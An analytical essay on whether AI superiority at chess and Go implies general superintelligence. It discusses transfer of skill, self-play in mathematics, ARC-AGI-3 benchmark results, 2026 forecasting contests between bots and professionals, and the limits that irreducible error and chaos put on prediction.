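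The range of human chess ratings is wide compared with the machines' lead over the best human. Carlsen's record rating is about 2,100 points above a beginner's, while Stockfish is about 1,300 points above Carlsen even on the 2026 engine list that rates it highest. A beginner and a champion have the same kind of brain, with about the same number of neurons. If training can produce a 2,100-point gap between two such brains, a machine's smaller lead over the champion is not by itself evidence of a fundamentally higher kind of mind.

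## Whether skill at games carries over to other abilities

The programs' lead over people is a lead at board games. Those who cite it as evidence for vastly superhuman intelligence draw at least three different conclusions from it:

- A program that beats everyone at chess or Go is already more intelligent than people.
- The method that made it superhuman at games will make programs superhuman at other things.
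- People studied these games for centuries and still played far below the ceiling, so they are probably far below it at other tasks too.

Any one of these could be true without the others. For example, a method could work in every field even if each program it produced could do only one thing.

### What people expected of a chess machine

In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Hackett's *The biggest mistake in AI research* quotes this as a classic error. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. It took forty, and the machine that beat Kasparov could only play chess.

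The expectation was reasonable at the time because all good chess players were people, who need memory, planning and the ability to learn from defeat. But Chollet has pointed out that engineers who care only about chess can take shortcuts. For instance, they can give a program the board as a list of numbers, so it never has to recognize a knight by sight. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, wrote that chess programs have some of a human player's abilities but rely on the fairly small number of moves worth considering.

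Hackett argues that when a chess computer plays, a human is really playing indirectly, because a human programmed it. This argument fits Deep Blue, whose designers supplied much of its chess knowledge, better than AlphaZero, which learned its own strategy. But AlphaZero is just as narrow and can't do other kinds of work, such as checking a contract.

Some people have still concluded that AlphaZero is more intelligent than we are. *Is Superintelligence Here Already?*, an online forum post, says that AI "has already far surpassed our own level of intelligence" and offers to give £250 to charity if someone finds a flaw in the argument. In the comments, its author argues that we would all call a person superintelligent if they took up chess, Go and shogi and became far better than everyone else within a couple of weeks. Others replied that computers have been better than people at arithmetic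 for decades, and that "superintelligence" usually means something much more general.

We would probably call that person superintelligent, because we would assume that a remarkable general ability let them learn three games so quickly. Whether it is reasonable to assume the same of a machine depends on why, and how closely, chess skill and intelligence are correlated in people.

### Chess and intelligence in people

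Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, combined the results of 19 studies with 1,779 participants.

| Ability | Correlation with chess skill | Variation in chess skill it accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) | 0.24 | 6% |
| Knowledge and comprehension | 0.22 | 5% |
| Short-term memory | 0.25 | 6% |
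| Processing speed | 0.24 | 6% |
| Full-scale IQ | 0.10 (not statistically significant) | Less than 1% |

The figure for IQ is an average of only six results. One of them, from a small group of elite young players, was a strong negative correlation of −0.51. Without that group, the average rises to 0.24, which is similar to the other figures.

A correlation of 0.24 is weak. If the relationship is linear, a player who is three standard deviations above the average player in chess skill should be only 0.24 × 3 = 0.72 standard deviations above that average in general ability, or about 11 IQ points. Beating Kasparov at chess is therefore only modest evidence of high general intelligence, even in a human. This weakens the forum author's argument that people should worry about AlphaZero unless they are far more intelligent than Kasparov, Lee Sedol and everyone else who plays these games.

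Fluid reasoning correlated more strongly with chess skill among young players (0.32) than among adults (0.11), and more among unranked players (0.32) than ranked ones (0.14). Intelligence may help most while someone is learning, before thousands of hours of practice become more important. Burgoyne and colleagues are cautious about this because nearly all the adults were ranked and most of the children were not, so the effects of age and skill are hard to separate. The ranked players also differed less in strength than chess players in general do, which lowers any correlation. Similarly, height predicts little about who is the best player on a professional basketball team, because everyone on it is tall.

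Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, report that chess players score about half a standard deviation above non-players on cognitive tests, but this correlation doesn't show that chess makes people more intelligent. They also combined experiments in which children took chess lessons, and found that these children ended up 0.34 standard deviations ahead of the comparison groups overall and 0.38 ahead in mathematics. In most of these experiments, however, the comparison group did nothing special, so the gains could have come from the excitement of a new activity or from expecting to improve. In the only study that gave the other children an alternative activity, the advantage was 0.10.

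Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, found an even smaller effect. In the three samples of children with an active comparison group, chess lessons improved other abilities by an average of 0.01 standard deviations after a correction for unpublished results. Three samples are very few, but similar analyses of music lessons, video games and memory training also gave results close to zero. Practice did help with tasks very similar to the one people had practised. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* connects this pattern with an old theory by the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth, who proposed that the amount of transfer between two tasks depends on how much they have in common.

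So in people, intelligence seems to help with chess, but chess doesn't noticeably increase intelligence. If general ability has a correlation of $a$ with chess skill and $b$ with some other skill, and nothing else connects the two skills, then the correlation between them is

$$r = a \times b$$

For example, if $a = 0.24$ and $b = 0.5$, then $r$ is 0.12. The correlation comes entirely from the general ability that the two skills share. A chess engine gets its strength from search and millions of practice games, not general ability, so its $a$ is effectively zero. Its chess rating therefore gives no information about how well it would do anything else.

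### Could AlphaZero become a general agent?

A narrow program might still become general by improving itself. Jebari and Lundborg (2020), in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, argue that AlphaZero could not. Their argument distinguishes beliefs from desires:

1. An agent can gain new beliefs by itself, through learning.
2. It can gain new desires only by deriving them from desires it already has, or through an outside influence such as a programmer or natural selection.
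3. To act in many different contexts, an agent needs "productive" desires, meaning ones that can guide behaviour across those contexts.
4. Productive desires cannot be derived from unproductive ones.
5. A system that starts with only unproductive desires therefore cannot become a general agent through self-improvement alone.

AlphaZero's only aim is to win the game on the board. However good it becomes, that aim gives it no reason to learn French.

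The fourth step is the most open to dispute. Someone who wanted only to win at chess might have reason to earn money for a trainer or to bribe an opponent, so a narrow desire can guide behaviour in many contexts if the agent knows enough about the world. AlphaZero has no information about the world, though, and its training never rewards it for getting any. The argument therefore works for AlphaZero, but partly because AlphaZero cannot perceive the world rather than because its goal is narrow.

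Jebari and Lundborg accept that people could build a general agent on purpose. Their argument is also about agency rather than ability, and a system with no lasting goals of its own could still outperform people at most tasks if users told it what to do each time.

### Where self-play works

The method behind AlphaZero has been used much more widely than any of the programs it produced. It mainly requires that the developers know the rules exactly, that a computer can try things out with little computation, and that there is a clear score. In *AI super-intelligent to play Go, and math?*, Varoquaux (2025) emphasizes fast experiments and the ease of checking whether one has "won" most.

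The speed of each game mattered because AlphaZero learned from so many. If each of 60 million practice games had been an experiment that took a day, running them would have taken about 164,000 years one after another, or 164 years in a thousand laboratories working in parallel.

| Field | Exact rules? | Cheap trials? | Clear score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writing a faster sorting program | Yes | Yes | Yes, speed and correct output |
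| Proving a stated theorem | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a computer checks the proof |
| Finding a drug that slows ageing | No | No | Only after years |
| Negotiating a peace treaty | No | No | People disagree about what counts as success |

DeepMind has applied the method to several problems of the kind in the second and third rows. In 2022 it turned the search for faster ways to multiply grids of numbers into a single-player game for its AlphaTensor program. Each move is one step of a procedure, and shorter procedures score higher. In arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, AlphaTensor found a way to multiply four-by-four grids that takes 47 multiplications, two fewer than the best previously known procedure. In 2023 AlphaDev found shorter programs for sorting a few items, which engineers added to a widely used software library.

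AlphaProof applied the method to mathematical proofs. A network proposes steps in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof and reject any that are invalid. A complete proof earns a reward, and training makes the network more likely to propose the steps that led to it. In July 2024, AlphaProof and a separate system for geometry together reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, much longer than contestants get.

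These results support the claim that the method works outside games, but each system had its own network and could not do the others' tasks. AlphaTensor, for example, could not sort a list. People also had to turn each problem into something like a game, which is the hard part in fields such as medicine and diplomacy. In February 2025, Varoquaux considered computer games the only field in which machines had achieved true superintelligence, and named mathematics as the next candidate.

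### Games as training for language models

Language models are a better test of transfer because one model attempts many kinds of task. In the 2025 project SPIRAL, Bo Liu, Leon Guertler and colleagues trained a small language model by having it play simple games against itself. After training only on Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker, the model scored 8.6% higher on mathematics tests and 8.4% higher on tests of general reasoning. The researchers think the game taught it habits such as working through cases one by one and calculating expected values.

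This looks like the far transfer that chess lessons fail to produce in children, but the same doubt about comparison groups applies. Also in 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues rewarded a mathematical language model at random. Its score on a standard mathematics test still rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 when they rewarded correct answers. The effect largely disappeared in other families of models. Some models evidently have abilities that almost any further training brings out, so a gain after poker practice is convincing evidence of transfer only if it exceeds the gain from equally long training on something irrelevant.

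Language models still played chess poorly in August 2025. OpenAI's o3 won a chess tournament for language models that month, beating xAI's Grok 4 by four games to nil in the final, and Magnus Carlsen put its strength at roughly that of a player rated 1200. Dongyoon Hwang and colleagues trained language models directly on chess and found that they levelled off far below expert strength. Models have improved enormously since then, so these results are a poor guide to how they play now. They do show that a system can be useful for many tasks while playing chess far worse than a free program on a phone. A language model with access to a computer also doesn't need to be good at chess itself, because it can run the chess engine Stockfish.

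### Unfamiliar games

A more general test is whether a system can learn a game it has never seen. Chollet's ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, consists of small puzzle games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no preparation solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1%.

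The score depends on how many actions a player needs. On each level it is

$$\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2\right)$$

where the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If the human needs 10 actions and the machine 100, the machine gets 1%, so trying everything at random earns almost nothing.

The results improved quickly. The standard setup lets a model keep only the notes it writes. A second setup also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

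| Model | When | Standard setup | With reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | 0.37% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | |

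The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Astra's 99.9% clearly depended on the surrounding software, or "harness", but the model mattered too, since GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with similar settings. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits only the software. Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, accepts general-purpose settings that are open to every customer, but not software built for the benchmark. That seems fair, since human players also remember what they were thinking a move ago. But software tailored to one game may not help with another. With a handmade harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game that the harness's designers knew and 0% on one that they didn't.

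ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The model turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the position. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 "未知に挑む力"人間超える* adds that it needed 51.7% fewer actions than people on average. Astra learned each new game within a few moves, which is much closer to what Chollet means by intelligence than AlphaZero's millions of practice games are. But it brought enormous knowledge from its training, which Chollet's definition counts against it. The size of its lead is also hard to judge from the score, which stops rising once a machine is as efficient as the human it is compared with.

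Developers may also have trained their models on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5's gain over the previous model was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than the previous model in one game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar puzzles, although the test can't show what data Anthropic used.

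Engineers can still take shortcuts, as they did with chess. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million adjustable settings, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% on the public version of ARC-AGI-2. That earlier set of puzzles was also meant to require general reasoning. ARC Prize itself says that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't prove that a system has general intelligence, because the games are small and closed.

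Skill at mathematics didn't guarantee skill at the ARC-AGI-3 games either. OpenAI says in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that it was puzzled by the low score of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto asked how such a model could fail at games that most people can beat. Part of the reason was that the standard setup discarded the model's reasoning after every move. Even when the setup kept its reasoning, the model earned less than half of the available score.

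### Whether the scores share a common factor

Psychologists summarize the correlation between people's mental abilities as a general factor, or *g*. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a similar pattern in a 2024 study of 591 language models, whose scores on different tests were positively correlated and fitted a general factor. The same year, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that a single number per model could account for nearly 80% of the variation in scores across a set of common tests.

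The correlation between models' scores in different subjects doesn't prove that improving a model at one thing improves it at everything, because the better models may simply have had more practice in each subject. Suppose three developers give their models 10, 20 and 40 units of practice at law, and the same amounts at mathematics, and that practice at one never helps with the other. The model with the most practice will still come first in both subjects, and the scores will be perfectly correlated. Larger models with more data and more computing power tend to be better at most things, so comparing weak models with strong ones will nearly always show a common factor.

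An experiment that adds training in one subject and keeps everything else the same is better evidence of transfer than correlations between test scores. The common factor in language models' scores does show that these models usually improve at many things together. Chess engines do not. Stockfish, for example, has gained hundreds of rating points without improving at anything else.

### The mathematics of 2026

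In November 2026 Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for large enough $s$ is

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, where it equals zero at infinitely many points. The hypothesis is that all of these points, apart from some well-understood cases, lie on the line where the real part of $s$ is ½. If true, this limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard formula for estimating their number is off by at most about 1.1 million.

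Computers had already checked trillions of these points, but there are infinitely many, so checking could never cover them all. The proof needed a very long chain of reasoning in which every step had to be correct. According to thezvi, in *AI #196*, Anthropic later used Claude to shorten the Lean version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Alpöge says the mathematician guided the approach until Claude got far ahead near the end. The result therefore shows that an expert and a machine working together can do what generations of mathematicians could not, but it doesn't show what Claude would have done without that guidance.

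The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is a different sort of achievement. The conjecture is about maps that move points around according to polynomial formulas, such as

$$(x, y) \mapsto (x + y^2,\ y)$$

The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. For the map $(x, y) \mapsto (x + y^2, y)$ it is 1 everywhere, and another polynomial map, $(u, v) \mapsto (u - v^2, v)$, undoes it. The Jacobian conjecture was that if a polynomial map's determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can always undo it. By July 2026, people working with Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample in three dimensions. Any counterexample must send two different points to the same place, so anyone can check one by calculating the determinant and trying the two points. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that this one is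 extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

Finding the map was like finding a brilliant chess move, because the difficulty lay in knowing where to look. The Riemann hypothesis result is stronger evidence that machines can sustain long reasoning. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes other results from the same weeks: separate proofs by OpenAI and Anthropic that some easily defined polynomials are hard to compute, and OpenAI's proof of the exact rate at which the work of multiplying large matrices grows with their size. Several of these results share a framework from the geometry of tensors, so ideas evidently carried over from one problem to another within mathematics.

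Claude is a general-purpose model that has done mathematics beyond what any mathematician had managed, and people use the same family of models to write software, summarize documents and answer medical questions. This breadth matters for the inference from games because AlphaZero was superhuman but narrow. Faisal reports that ARC Prize sees the same abilities behind the Riemann and Navier–Stokes proofs as behind success at ARC-AGI-3: finding goals, planning, remembering and exploring. This is a plausible interpretation of results in two fields, but it doesn't measure transfer between them.

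A participant in *Is Superintelligence Here Already?* quotes a 2018 passage in which the mathematician Steven Strogatz imagined AlphaInfinity, a descendant of AlphaZero. AlphaInfinity would at first write elegant proofs that show why a theorem is true, but machines would eventually become so fast that people could check its results without understanding them. A computer-checked proof of 17.4 million lines is closer to that later stage than to the elegant proofs.

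The mathematics is also new evidence that human performance is not the ceiling outside games. It is better evidence than chess in one way, because prime numbers, unlike chess, were not invented for entertainment. But both cases involve a selection effect. People lose interest in a game once they can play it perfectly, as most adults have with noughts and crosses, so the games that still have champions are those with room for improvement. Famous open problems are likewise problems that people have failed to solve. Neither games nor open problems are a random sample of the tasks people do, so they don't show how much room there is above human performance at a typical task.

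### Fields where nobody can check the answer

Mathematics has almost everything that self-play needs, including a way for computers to check proofs. Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that superiority in such fields won't quickly become general. He disputes the idea that once AI can do AI research, it will soon be better than people at everything, without leaving the data centre. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

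Reed argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice. AI companies have an enormous amount of code for their models to practise on, because the written record of programming is the work itself. For most other jobs, they have only descriptions and advice. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. "There is no Github for closing a Series B," he writes, meaning that no public archive records, step by step, how founders persuade investors to fund a growing company. More efficient learning wouldn't help if the relevant data don't exist.

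Reed thinks simulation wouldn't solve the problem either. A machine that can't observe real success has to rely on a substitute, and it may improve only at the substitute. He cites a finding that on SWE-Bench, a programming test, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Some information also doesn't exist until people act. Nobody knows exactly what customers will pay for a new product before it goes on sale, so no simulator can contain that information. As an example from his own experience, Reed says he spends weeks planning his strategy for Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours, and the plan is useless within five minutes of play.

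Reed's argument explains well why AI's abilities are so uneven, and it identifies what chess and mathematics have in common. But his first premise, that AI systems become good at what they practise rather than building up a single general ability, may be too strong, and he supports it with examples rather than data. People often do well at things they have hardly practised. A new ambassador may have negotiated few treaties, and relies on knowledge of history, people and language learned elsewhere. Language models may be able to do the same to some extent. If so, there is nearly always some relevant data, even when nobody has recorded the task itself.

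Most of the ARC-AGI-3 results also came after Reed's essay appeared in May 2026, when the best models still scored around 1%. By September a model could work out the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people. Reed had doubted that researchers in a data centre could perfect a method of learning on the job without a varied set of real problems to test it on. The results weaken that doubt only somewhat. The games are quick and have a definite end, whereas a business can take years to fail, and even then its owner may not know why. Developers may also have trained their models on similar games.

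Reed expects superintelligence to come through wide use of AI in the economy, where customers, voters and profits supply the missing feedback. His argument is therefore mainly about how fast AI could become generally superior to people, and whether a company could achieve this in secret. If he is right, a machine could surpass every mathematician and still need years of real negotiations to become better than human diplomats.

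## How much room other tasks leave above human performance

A mind could reason far better than we do and still get results only slightly better than ours. In noughts and crosses, for example, a competent child never loses, so even a superintelligence could do no better than draw. The child already plays at the *ceiling*, the best performance any system could reach given the rules and the available information. Machines could overtake people by so much at chess and Go because even the best players were well below the ceiling. How far machines could go beyond people in politics, medicine or business depends partly on how far below the ceiling people are in those fields.

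### Errors that no amount of thought removes

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. Someone who has worked this out and always guesses heads is right 70% of the time, and nobody who knows only the results of earlier tosses can do better. Forecasters usually give probabilities instead of guesses, and a common measure of their accuracy is the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the probability and the result, with heads counting as 1 and tails as 0, so lower is better. If the true chance of heads is $p$ and a forecaster says $q$, the expected score is

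$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (p-q)^2$$

The term $p(1-p)$ is the *irreducible error*, which remains even if the forecaster uses all the available information perfectly. Better judgement can shrink only the other term. For this coin the irreducible error is 0.21. Someone who knows nothing and says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who says 60% scores 0.22. The second forecaster's score is three quarters of the way from 0.25 to the best possible score, so no mind could improve on it by much.

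The limit depends on what information is available. A high-speed camera that filmed the coin leaving the thumb might let a machine predict most tosses. A machine can get past such a limit by collecting more information, but not by better analyzing the information everyone already has.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use irreducible error to argue that chess is unusual. They think human limitations matter so much in few real-world tasks that AI can "blow past human performance". In many other areas, they expect the irreducible error to be high and people to be near the limit already. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and have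 simple software. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

The prediction about persuasion is hard to test because a proper experiment would require talking people into harming themselves. Forecasts are much easier to score, and Scott Alexander's July 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* calls forecasting "a great test case". Alexander generally disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor but had found no decisive refutation of this prediction.

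Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis allows for AI to have large effects, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, September 2025) restated the thesis and announced a book for 2027. The guide and the original piece both came out before the results that now bear most directly on the prediction.

### Forecasting contests in 2026

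The forecasting site Metaculus runs a seasonal contest, the Metaculus Cup, open to people and AI systems. In spring 2026, humans took the top two places and an AI came third. Metaculus users then gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer contest. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AIs came first, second and fifth in that contest, out of hundreds of entrants. No AI had won before. But a Cup has only about fifty questions, so winning against that many entrants takes luck as well as skill.

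Comparing teams is a better test. Metaculus compares the combined forecasts of ten professional forecasters with those of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' scores against the professionals, where zero would mean that the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bots' average score per question |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
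| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The scores are logarithmic, so −20 means roughly that the bots gave the outcomes that occurred probabilities 18% lower than the professionals did, and −0.26 means a quarter of 1% lower. Two equally good teams would show a gap at least as large as the one in summer 2026 more than nine times in ten. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

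Results on another test, ForecastBench, support the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on statistical extrapolation.

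Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some systems may just be copying prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as forecasts. On ForecastBench, the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an earlier model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* explains that each market question comes with the price from ten days before forecasts are due. Good Judgment provides human forecasts to clients, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection is reasonable. The objection is weaker against the Metaculus comparison, because Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

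*AI is not normal technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay, describes the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. It is too early to call the forecasting prediction falsified. Narayanan and Kapoor said that AI would not *meaningfully* outperform trained people, particularly in teams, and so far the bots have only matched a team of professionals. The AIs that won the Cup competed against individuals.

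### A ceiling, or a point on the way up

The tie is therefore consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but it is not much evidence for it. If people are near the ceiling, AI systems should catch up with them and then stop improving. If people are far below it, AI systems should also draw level for a while, but then pull ahead. Deep Blue's narrow victory over Kasparov in 1997 would have fitted either account, and chess engines then went on improving for decades.

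There is already some evidence that neither team has reached the ceiling. In spring 2026, Metaculus found that the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, while the bots won many of the others by larger margins. The teams were evidently giving different probabilities. Suppose two forecasters give an event the probabilities $a$ and $b$, and the result $y$ is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The squared error of their average is

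$$\left(\frac{a+b}{2}-y\right)^2 = \frac{(a-y)^2+(b-y)^2}{2} - \frac{(a-b)^2}{4}$$

If two forecasters are equally accurate but disagree, their average is more accurate than either, so neither was making the best use of their combined knowledge. But the gain may be small. If their probabilities typically differ by 20 percentage points, averaging improves the Brier score by only 0.01. This doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who say only that people are near the limit.

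Later results should help settle whether people are near the ceiling. If they are, the gap between them and the bots should stay close to zero even as AI models improve at other things. Otherwise, the bots should take a lead that grows with each generation of models. That lead might take a while to show up, because the 99 questions in the spring comparison left an uncertainty of about 3.6 points either way. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so reducing it to one point would take about 1,300 questions, or thirteen seasons of that size.

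The human benchmark may also rise. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. If advances in AI keep improving both AI forecasters and the people who use AI, the two could stay level while still well below the ceiling. A fair test of the prediction should therefore compare AI with people who use only simple tools, as Narayanan and Kapoor specified.

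Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI could surpass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. Alexander expected the answer to be fairly clear within a year and decisive within two.

### How much better forecasts could get

Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters and a 30% chance that it will level off near them. The post responds to Daniel Reeves, who argues that it will level off. Reeves co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports results and 6% for box office revenue. Perhaps the simple models had already captured most of what anyone could know in advance.

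Alexander replies that sport is a special case because leagues deliberately keep it unpredictable, capping salaries and sharing out new players so that teams are evenly matched. In the sports data, the markets' Brier score was 0.21, only 0.04 better than the 0.25 that comes from always saying 50%, and the same as the best possible score for the 70% coin. On Metaculus, the professionals' score is about 0.12, which is 0.13 better than always saying 50%. World events are evidently easier to predict than matches, at least on the questions that Metaculus asks. But the score doesn't show how much of that 0.12 is irreducible. If 0.11 of it is, almost no room for improvement remains, and if only 0.04 is, the professionals could cut their error by two thirds.

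Alexander tries to estimate how much room there is by analogy. He uses a scale on which an average person scores about 0, professional forecasters 35, the best human team 40 to 50, and a perfect forecaster 100. The last column of the table shows the average probability that the best possible AI would give to an event that is going to happen, when a market gives it a 50% chance.

| If AI's gain over the best people matched the gain from... | Highest AI score | Probability in place of 50% |
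|---|---|---|
| Simple models to prediction markets | 56 | 54% |
| Ordinary superforecasters to the best team | 65 | 56% |
| The best human chess to the best computer chess | 85 | 62% |

Alexander admits that these calculations are rough and use some guessed inputs, and forecasting may not resemble any of the three cases. But the calculations show how an enormous gain in skill can look modest in the results. Even a forecaster as far beyond people as chess engines are would, on average, move the market only from 50% to 62%.

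History is a reason to be wary of declaring that people have reached the limit of what is possible. In a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead, so the regular forecasters' results were far from the limit.

*Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, argues that the bots still have flaws that should be easy to fix, such as some being unable to read certain web pages. This is a good reason to expect better bots, but it is weaker evidence about how good they can get, because fixing the flaws might bring only a small gain. AI forecasters can also practise in a way that people can't. Developers can give a system a snapshot of old data, test its forecasts against what happened next, then wipe its memory and try again. This gives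 forecasting some of the quick, repeatable trials that made self-play work in games, though only for past events.

### Chaos and steering

Chaotic systems, in which tiny errors grow quickly, put a much firmer limit on prediction. Suppose that errors double every day, that the first measurement has an error of $e$, and that a forecast is useless once its error reaches $E$. The forecast is then useful for

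$$T = \log_2 \frac{E}{e} \text{ days}$$

Making measurements a thousand times better adds about ten days ($\log_2 1{,}000 \approx 10$), and making them a million times better adds only about twenty. Even a mind that understood the system perfectly would face this limit.

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala accepts that such limits exist and probably apply to human societies as well as to the weather, but points out that this doesn't show that humans are close to them. How much difference ten more days would make depends on how far ahead forecasters can already predict. If today's forecasts of some system reach three days ahead, ten more days would make them reach over four times as far. People may also be wasting information they already have, in which case they could improve their forecasts without better measurements.

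Chaos also limits some predictions much more than others. Forecasters can't tell whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, though they can predict that July will be warmer than January.

An agent that can act on a system doesn't always need to predict it far ahead. If errors double every day, they grow about a thousandfold in ten days, but an agent that measures and corrects the system daily only has to deal with one doubling at a time. A cyclist can't predict every wobble in the next minute but stays upright by correcting each one as it comes.

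Sotala describes a fire that shows the value of reacting well. A lieutenant's crew was spraying water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire, but the water had little effect, and the room was unusually hot and quiet. The lieutenant sensed that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. The floor then collapsed, because the fire was in a basement he didn't know about. He hadn't predicted the collapse, but he noticed that the fire wasn't behaving as he expected.

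Reacting works only if the agent can act often enough and with enough effect. It helps little with irreversible decisions, such as whether to start a war. Where it does work, a machine that can notice and correct a problem in a millisecond has an advantage over people, even if it can predict no further ahead than they can.

### Facts that reasoning cannot supply

More intelligence also can't replace facts that nobody has collected. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's argument that any intelligent system is limited by knowledge it can get only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that each generation of AI models has been more intelligent than the last, and that one will eventually exceed human intelligence. That may well be right, but it doesn't answer Pinker's point about knowledge, which is close to Kelly's point that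 more intelligence can't speed up certain experiments.

The economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski make a more precise case in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. They are interested in problems that more data of the same kind cannot solve. In a May 2024 poll, 54.4% of those who answered preferred Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted had answered. If a share $r$ of people respond, and a share $s$ of them support a candidate, then the candidate's support among everyone lies between

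$$rs \quad \text{and} \quad rs + (1-r)$$

The lower figure assumes that none of the people who didn't respond support the candidate, and the upper figure assumes that they all do. For this poll, the range is 0.7% to 99.4%. A poll ten times as large with the same response rate would not narrow the range.

Pollsters get a precise answer by assuming that non-respondents resemble respondents. Dominitz and Manski find this assumption hard to believe and prefer weaker ones. For example, assuming that support among non-respondents is within five percentage points of support among respondents would shrink the range to about 49% to 59%. This assumption also needs evidence, such as follow-up studies of people who ignored earlier polls.

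The same difficulty affects any question about what would have happened otherwise. Doctors can't see how a patient who took one drug would have done on another. If they assign the drugs at random, they can compare the average results, but many trials lose patients before they finish. Governments can rarely assign economic policies at random. The Earth's climate has only one history, so several different climate models can fit it reasonably well.

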